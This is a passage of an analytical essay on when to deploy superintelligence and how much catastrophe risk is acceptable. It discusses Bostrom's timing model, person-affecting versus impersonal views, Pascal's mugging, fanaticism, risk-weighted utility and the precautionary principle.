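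If life after the launch is twice as good, by contrast, the 44% rises to 72% and the 29-year wait disappears. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, no improvement in quality, however large, justifies an immediate launch at a risk above 34%. When the future is that good, the chance of reaching it matters most, and at such risks a year of research adds more to that chance than a year of deaths and discounting takes away.

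Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and Bostrom allows for this. He uses a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose value. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, this raises the best delay before launch from 6.7 to 8.4 years, by which time the risk is still about 21%. Such estimates concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they hold for lives of many centuries.

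Someone might argue further that a life is complete at around seventy, so later years add little. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays but thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value another year of life, but weak evidence about the value of a nine-hundredth year.

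### A short pause before deployment

In the simple timing model, safety research advances at a constant pace. Bostrom expects it to go fastest after developers build the system and before they deploy it widely, when researchers could study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Once they had solved the easiest problems, progress would slow.

In a more detailed model, once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months and 25% a year for the next twelve. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year thereafter. The first sixteen months therefore cut the risk almost in half. If the system is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, the best pause after the system arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and sixteen months if it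 is 50%.

If developers could also choose how quickly to reach that stage, they would often do best to hurry there and then pause before launch, a strategy the paper calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same example, if the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for sixteen months and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

The length of the best pause depends heavily on the model's inputs. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's results end exactly when the initial burst of research ends or at the end of the following year, because the assumed progress slows at those points. The model gives a good reason to pause while safety research is going unusually well, but it cannot be used to predict how long that will last. It also assumes that catastrophe can occur only at launch, so a system capable of killing everyone stays harmless while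 researchers study it. If the danger begins when the system is built, there is much less reason to hurry to that stage.

Testing makes a fixed date less useful. In another version of the model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is and from time to time run a test that it fails with probability equal to its risk. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass the test nine times out of ten. Even these weak tests help. In the example with five years to go, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

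Much also depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because the pause would end automatically when a rival caught up. At present, such leads last only a few months. A government or international ban could last longer, but it could also become permanent or drive the work into secret programmes. For such reasons, Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

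### Whether possible people count

All of these results assume a person-affecting view. Bostrom acknowledges that they leave out future generations and other matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. The impersonal view leads to a very different answer, and Bostrom also wrote one of its best-known defences.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) holds that a delay of over ten million years in settling space would be justified if it cut by one percentage point the risk of extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The group of galaxies that includes our own has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses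 all of it. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that, or ten million years.

The two views lead to different launch dates if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the best time to launch is after eight months, when the risk is 18.6%. Someone who counted a billion years of future generations would keep waiting as long as another year of research reduced the risk by more than one in a billion. If research kept up its pace and nothing else threatened humanity in the meantime, the wait would last about 160 years and leave a risk of about 1 in 100 million. The two calculations use the same assumptions about AI and medicine and differ only in whether they count possible people.

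Bostrom's 2026 paper works out in detail a conclusion from his 2003 paper, so he has not simply changed sides. The 2003 paper's section on person-affecting views concludes that their supporters should put more emphasis on speed and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

The main argument for a person-affecting view is that failing to create someone harms nobody. If humanity ends, the people who would have been born later are not harmed, because they never exist. In principle, the view still protects people who will be born in any case. But Bostrom points out that almost any decision with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, and so who is born. Hardly any future person is then better or worse off because of the decision, so in practice the view gives future people almost no weight.

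Many people find a strict person-affecting view hard to accept. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, imagines that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. The view implies that little is wrong with this, but Habryka expects that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Habryka also objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. For example, a medieval society that believed a potion had a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all should have drunk it, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, more than the 40 they could otherwise expect.

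Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the comfort of people now alive. In that respect they act more like planners who care about current citizens than like planners who care equally about everyone who might ever live. Another participant cited a survey in which people asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people but pointed out that this is very different from not caring about them at all.

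The weight people give to future generations greatly affects the result. One reader rebuilt the timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6%. In every case where immediate launch had been best in the paper's simple timing results, the best choice became a delay of at least four years. The case for haste therefore requires people to give future generations almost no weight, and few people seem to hold that view.

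The eleven-year delay would not harm everyone equally, however. In the model, nearly a quarter of the people now alive would die while waiting, although at actual death rates it would be less than a tenth. The full impersonal view is even harder to accept, since it implies letting everyone now alive die of old age to remove a risk that had already become remote.

### What people now alive want

Someone who cares only about people now alive can also reject the calculation, because those people want things other than more years of good life. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

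Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. Concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he suggested that the two may roughly cancel out. An advanced AI might also help people understand the world better. Bostrom left the wish for the world's survival to a possible future analysis of how to minimize extinction risk.

Anyone who gives that last reply concedes a lot. If a grandmother wants humanity to continue after her death, extinction would frustrate the wish of someone alive today. A person-affecting view that counts people's wishes as well as their years of life would have to count hers, and so would give weight to humanity's survival even if possible people don't matter in themselves.

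In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises the same problem and doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. Häggström suspects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would dismiss the question and not agree even to 1%. No survey supports this guess. Supporters of an early launch could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers that unacceptably paternalistic when the launch carries a 95% chance that everyone dies. Häggström also criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent.

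Häggström is angriest about the paper's restriction to existing people, which he calls "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour speed and, when challenged, say that they only show where one ethical view leads. Kulveit made a similar complaint and expected people to quote the surgery comparison without its qualifications. Bostrom accepted that this was plausible. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may form part of a more complicated view and is therefore worth examining alone. Examining a view this way is normal in philosophy, but the complaint still has some force because the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations do not count.

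Another objection concerns a footnote in the paper where Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader applied this to a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the launch is justified under the simple model, although most people would regard it as mass murder.

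The reader then argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97% of people for certain. After the certain killing, about 246 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Anyone who rejects the certain killing and cares even slightly about future generations should therefore reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, and that a risk is not acceptable just because it is below the break-even level. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, and that the certain killing would produce very unequal outcomes, which some people consider bad in itself. These are fair points, but they bring in moral considerations that the model omits. Some of them also count against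 the gamble, because a company that launches a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to advance.

### Doubts about the extra years

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. Bostrom said in the discussion that the number was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to answer people who assume that a substantial AI risk must lower life expectancy. The exact figure hardly matters for that purpose, because a life expectancy of 400 years would still give a break-even risk of 90%.

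The simple model treats the longer life as certain if the launch succeeds. Suppose a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40. They could then expect 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77%. With a chance of one in a hundred, it would be 25%. The figures are the same if only a tenth or a hundredth of people receive the treatment and everyone has an equal chance of being one of them. Doubt about longevity therefore has to be very strong to defeat the argument by itself. It has more force when combined with discounting, which removes most of the value of the later centuries.

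Some outcomes may be worse than immediate death. One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that powerful people might make a superintelligence obey them and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The paper's model gives zero value to the years after a failed launch, so it leaves out any future that people would find worse than death. Even a modest probability of such a future could lower the acceptable risk considerably, especially if it lasted as long as the future after a successful launch.

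The simple model credits AI with all the added years, though people now alive might get some of them in another way. This is perhaps its most practical problem, and Jones's model shares it. If there were a one in four chance that other research would give people 1,400 years anyway, the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 73%. The effect on timing could be larger. Bostrom gives the example of a world that expects to slow ageing by 90% within five years. Such a world might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, because fewer people would die during that time than now die in ten years.

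Several readers thought that such alternatives belonged in the main calculation, and some added cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that longevity research has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. New treatments need long clinical trials, and even then take time to reach most of the world. But AI systems well short of superintelligence may speed up the research. To the extent that they can, the lives of people now alive are a reason to use those systems in medicine and to take more time over superintelligence.

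## Very small probabilities and attitudes to risk

Every calculation so far has multiplied a probability by a value, however tiny the probability and however large the value. The figures in Bostrom's 2003 argument for caution imply that 10²³ people might one day be alive at once. By this method, a 1 in 10 trillion chance of creating or preventing that future would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the whole present population. This expected-value rule is the simplest form of expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and aversion to risk among four major challenges to that theory.

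### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise to use magic to give the philosopher Blaise Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in return for his wallet. If Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and someone who maximizes expected value should accept. Lowering the estimate doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger can always promise more.

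*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for buying it is that everyday acts have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's whole future.

Both sides of the debate about AI can argue like this, using probabilities that nobody could test. A developer can say that a medical model has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of starting a chain of discoveries that fills the galaxies with happy people, and that this outweighs any harm the model might do on Earth. An opponent can say there is the same chance that the model will end humanity and so prevent that future, and that this outweighs all the lives saved by drugs the model helps develop.

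*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two events, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel out. This argument works less well for AI, because there are plausible ways for an AI model to save humanity and to destroy it. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with 10²³ lives at stake, a difference too small for anyone to measure would determine whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss.

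### Recklessness and timidity

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative to expected value also has a serious problem. In its example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, the number of years on the ticket is a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so its owner is almost certain to die that night.

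On a *reckless* theory, people should give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a big enough prize. On a *timid* theory, they may sometimes refuse an increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. Anyone who rejects both kinds of theory must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Full netting is reckless if value has no upper limit, while Jones's planner, whose utility has a ceiling, is timid.

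Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to defend. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. A further change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. Each change looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, so it must also imply that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

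Timid theories also make present choices depend on distant events. If value has a ceiling and enough good lives have already existed in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity, because someone who would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a big enough finite prize will also give it up for the same tiny chance of an infinite prize. A reckless person also has to value some gambles more than any of their possible results. The best-known example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, but any actual payment is finite, so a reckless person would always want to trade the winnings for another play.

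The same dilemma arises for losses, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a limit, since an extra year of misery seems just as bad however many came before it. Extinction is different because it destroys good lives, so a ceiling on the value of good lives limits the loss from extinction as well as the benefit of a magnificent future. People who use a ceiling to dismiss arguments about settling galaxies have to accept that it also weakens the impersonal case against risking extinction.

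### The case for fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computers made from an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Fanaticism implies that the research is the better choice, however small the chance.

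Wilkinson admits this seems absurd but thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people rated a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings matter for AI whether or not fanaticism is right, because 1% is well within the range of serious estimates of the danger.

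Part of Wilkinson's defence concerns scale. Suppose that no prize with a 1 in a billion chance, however large, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some such prize is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying both goods by 1,000 reverses the ranking, which is odd if every life counts equally. If no such prize is better, then even the smallest certain good is at least as good as any prize at 1 in a billion. There must then be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between 1 in a billion and certainty, such that a trivial good at the slightly higher probability is at least as good as an enormous good at the slightly lower one.

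The main objection to fanaticism is that it leads to an obsession with infinity. A consistent fanatic would decide whether to release the medical model by asking which choice gave the better chance of infinite value. The drugs, the pathogen and the 8.2 billion people now alive would matter only as far as they affected that chance. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some arguments for fanaticism are problems only for the less plausible moderate theories, and that the others are problems for fanaticism too. With so much unsettled, it would be unwise to let a decision about AI depend on fanaticism being true.

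### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. According to Wilkinson, one of Monton's reasons is that maximizing expected value works well on average over many repetitions, but no one gets enough attempts at a long shot in one lifetime. Wilkinson answers that so many people make moral choices that, across the world, even long shots eventually succeed.

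The argument that gains and losses average out over many gambles fails when a loss means extinction, because humanity could not gamble again. A thousand AI releases, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, carry a combined extinction risk of 63%, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to benefit from the releases that went well.

Ignoring risks below some probability cut-off is a flawed rule, because how small a probability is depends on how people divide up the risk. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 risk per century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute. A developer could get below any cut-off by assessing each minute of a model's use separately. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping risks together. The danger on a single drive is tiny, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so wearing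 a seatbelt makes sense as a habit that reduces that risk. By the same reasoning, a developer should assess the combined risk of all the releases it expects to make.

Grouping does not help with cases close to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a risk of extinction just below it is ignored, even though a risk of one death just above it counts in full. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of applying a cut-off either brings back fanatical choices or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

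Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates objective chances, such as those in a lottery, from degrees of confidence that reflect ignorance about how the world works. It defends rounding down low degrees of confidence. Estimates of AI risk are degrees of confidence of this kind, so the defence would apply to them if they were low enough.

Most estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI are far too high to be ignored as very small probabilities. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 as an example of a cut-off below which probabilities might be ignored. A threshold high enough to exclude the sceptics' figure would also exclude many dangers that people sensibly insure against. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023)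 rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Kosonen similarly argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who ignore tiny probabilities can still give priority to the long-term future.

A cut-off could still matter when a company releases one model. It would exclude from the calculation the developer's 1 in 10 trillion chance of filling the galaxies and the opponent's 1 in 10 trillion chance of preventing it. It would also exclude the whole risk of catastrophe if the developer could show that the risk was, say, one in a billion, but very few arguments are reliable enough to establish a probability that low.

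### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a developer's safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

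If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong, the second half of the formula comes to 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The first half adds almost one in a million, so the corrected figure is about 11 in a million. If the report had claimed one in a billion, the corrected figure would still be about 10 in a million. The two claims differ by a factor of a thousand, but in both cases nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

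The chance of error is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even careful work on dangerous subjects goes wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

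Particle physics is a closer parallel, since physicists have had to consider whether their experiments might destroy the Earth. Before one American collider opened, an influential analysis put the risk that it would turn the planet into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it reported.

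The argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the stars, but if they had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider's operators were lucky that their error had not hidden a greater danger.

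A physicist put the probability of disaster from the later collider at CERN below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little when the chance that it is wrong is much greater.

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong usually raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. The same correction lowers estimates close to certainty and barely changes those in the middle. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate is wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the estimate falls to 91%.

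The weakest part of the calculation is the 1% risk assumed if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what this number should be, and the formula adds an amount proportional to it to the report's estimate. If the assumed risk were 0.01%, the formula would add 0.1 in a million instead of ten in a million, and the corrected estimate would be only 1.1 in a million. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a low estimate is unproven than for producing a new one.

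A developer can reduce the problem by offering a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both will be wrong one time in a million, and the correction almost disappears. CERN took this approach in its safety case, arguing first that any black hole would evaporate and then that a stable one would be harmless. An AI developer could argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help make a pathogen, and separately that its safeguards would stop anyone from getting that knowledge if the model had it. But if both conclusions came from the same tests, one faulty test could undermine both.

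If netting is allowed only up to a risk limit of 1 in a million, a developer whose report claims exactly that figure has not met the limit, because the corrected risk is eleven times as high. The developer also has to show that its reasoning is reliable.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

We may also be uncertain how quickly disasters become less likely as they get bigger. If there is a 1 in 2 chance of losing 1 unit, a 1 in 4 chance of losing 2, a 1 in 8 chance of losing 4, and so on without end, each possibility adds half a unit to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probability instead fell to a quarter each time the loss doubled, each possibility would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. Economists say a distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly. Weitzman (2011) describes this as a race between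 falling probabilities and rising damages.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that under certain conditions, damages grow faster than their probabilities shrink. People have limited experience of how the climate behaves, and the economist Martin Weitzman argues that the uncertainty left after they have learned from it fattens the tail of the probability distribution. The company that could not decide between a risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000 is in a similar position, because its average risk depends mostly on the chance that the higher estimate is right. Weitzman also assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Expected losses can then grow without limit too, and people should be willing to pay almost anything to prevent the worst outcomes. This result is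 known as the dismal theorem, because it leaves cost-benefit analysis without a usable answer.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman was right to stress the choice of distribution, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus concluded that the right amount of protection depends partly on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent the disaster. This supports gradually releasing a model that its developer can withdraw, but is much less reassuring about superintelligence.

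Nordhaus's reply is persuasive for AI if only people now alive count. The largest possible loss is then 8.2 billion lives, so the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. The loss is also finite in Jones's models, because he sets the utility of death to zero. The total could become infinite only if there were no limit to the number of possible future lives, or to how much worse than death an outcome could be. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular theorem. Those ideas are easier to defend, because the least understood scenarios can account for most of the expected harm even when the total is finite.

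### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Saving ten lives for certain has the same expected value as a coin toss between saving nine and saving eleven, but many reasonable people would prefer the certain option. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to allow for this preference, and Beckstead and Thomas call it the best-defended alternative to the standard account of risk aversion.

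The calculation starts from the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of a quarter. The coin toss guarantees nine lives and has an even chance of saving two more. For this person it is worth 9 + 0.25 × 2, or 9.5 lives, so saving ten for certain is better.

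Now take a gamble with a 1% chance of losing everything. Let what is at stake be worth 100, and let *B* be the benefit if all goes well. Without any weighting, the gamble is worth taking if

0.99 × (100 + *B*) > 100

so *B* must be more than about 1.0% of what is at stake. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the 0.99 becomes 0.99², or 0.9801, and *B* must be more than about 2.0%. For small risks, squaring the probability roughly doubles the benefit required. In the opening case of a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, the medical model would have to prevent about fourteen weeks of the world's deaths instead of seven. This is a modest change compared with the disagreement about the risk itself, where serious estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

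The weighting has a much larger effect on the competing claims about galaxies. Squaring a 1 in 10 trillion chance of creating 10²³ lives reduces its value from 10 billion lives to a thousandth of one life. But if people already expect that future, a 1 in 10 trillion chance of losing it becomes twice as bad, equivalent to losing 20 billion lives. A cautious weighting therefore makes remote chances of gain count for far less and remote chances of loss count for more. It does not prevent recklessness, since a mugger could still persuade someone who uses it by promising a large enough future.

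People can choose how much weight to give a risk when they alone bear it, as a patient does before an operation, but a company that releases a dangerous model chooses for everyone. If the benefit is 1.5% of what is at stake and the risk is 1%, a developer who simply subtracts the expected loss from the expected benefit will go ahead, while members of the public who square the probability of the good outcome would refuse. The developer's attitude to risk seems a poor guide, because the developer takes a large share of the profits and bears only a small share of the loss. Jones's worry about entrepreneurs with an unusual tolerance for risk also applies here.

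Adopting the most cautious person's attitude would go too far the other way, because it would give that person a veto over nearly every new technology. Someone who used *r*(*p*) = *p*¹⁰⁰, for example, would refuse the same 1% risk unless the benefit was 1.7 times everything at stake. The most extreme rule is maximin, which considers only the worst possible outcome and which some supporters of the precautionary principle defend.

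Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, would avoid the problem by using no weighting in moral decisions. Zhao argues that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would want everyone to choose the option with the highest expected value each time. This argument is good for decisions about road safety or hospital budgets, where losses in one year can be made up in another. It is much weaker for extinction, because no later decisions could make up the loss.

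Some weighting therefore seems defensible, and a government has a better claim than a company to choose it, because a government answers to some of the people at risk and can apply the same weighting to every developer. But it does not answer to most of the people who would die in a global catastrophe, because they live in other countries.

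## The precautionary principle

Giving bad outcomes extra weight still requires some estimate of how likely they are. The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, is a rule for dangers that nobody can yet measure. Its basic idea is "better safe than sorry". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the principle is partly a response to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe harm. The principle's many versions give very different advice about AI.

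### Weak, strong and catastrophic versions

The best-known statement of the weak version is in the Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Under this version, if a government wanted the developer of the medical model to screen its users, the developer could not refuse merely because nobody had proved that the model could help make a pathogen. But the weak version doesn't specify how much screening the government should require, or whether it should allow the release.

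The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature says that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference agreed that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Supporters usually mean proof to some standard short of certainty, so a great deal depends on the standard. If the medical model's risk is 1 in 1,000, its developer would pass a test that required a risk below 1% but fail one that required a risk below 1 in a million.

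Some versions of the precautionary principle apply only to catastrophes. The philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated a rule that excludes any option with any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. This is the purest form of the view that benefits cannot offset a risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, it rules out every option, because some chance of catastrophe remains even if the developer withholds the model. A usable version has to be limited to credible threats.

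### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the strong version "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who requires proof that releasing the medical model is safe should also require proof that withholding it is safe. Nobody can prove that either, since some patients may die without the drugs. The strong version would therefore bar the regulator from either allowing or forbidding the release.

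The usual reply is that Sunstein criticizes an unrealistic version of the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that regulators had often imposed no rule, or a mild one such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in regulating had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm. Steel argues that this happens because influential companies profit soon, while the harm is uncertain or distant. That description fits AI companies well, but patients who would benefit from a new drug also have little influence.

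Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds several other replies inadequate. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence does not prevent paralysis if the harm from the precaution meets the same standard. A government also cannot appeal to a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to do good, because a ban is itself something the government does. A developer that withholds its own model can appeal to that duty, because it is only refraining from an act.

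Sunstein also considers the weak version trivial, arguing that no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions. But people do cite the lack of proof as an argument against precautions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, which said that California's 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed, would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

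Sunstein exempts some potential catastrophes from his objection. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but thinks it attractive under certain conditions.

### When to avoid the worst outcome

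Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B. Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that A might be better if the chance of being shot were only 1 in 10 million. The rule is therefore most plausible when the odds are unknown.

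Even when probabilities are unknown, a range of possible values may be enough to decide. Sunstein imagines a use of AI that costs $500 million and has benefits worth between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake, whatever the odds within that range. But this method fails if the possible harm ranges from none to human extinction.

Gardiner draws on the political philosopher John Rawls to say that maximin is reasonable under three conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above a minimum they can secure, and the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic.

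Superintelligence comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Serious estimates of the risk this century differ so widely that, under the break-even rule, the benefit needed to offset a risk of extinction could be anything from preventing seven weeks of the world's deaths to preventing 33 years of them. Developers can at least test a single model and its safeguards. Some critics of maximin say that people who know nothing about the odds should treat every outcome as equally likely and maximize expected value. Sunstein considers this arbitrary. If the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the risk is one in two, but dividing "no catastrophe" into "the drugs work" and "the drugs fail" lowers it to one in three.

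The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. It roughly holds for comfortable people who expect only higher incomes from AI, since in Jones's model, with risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth makes the average American's life only a sixth better. It does not hold for poor people, for whom a little more income could mean better food or a visit to a doctor. Someone with an incurable cancer has no secure minimum. Maximin also provides no clear guidance in this patient's case, because the worst outcome is an early death whether or not the developer releases the model.

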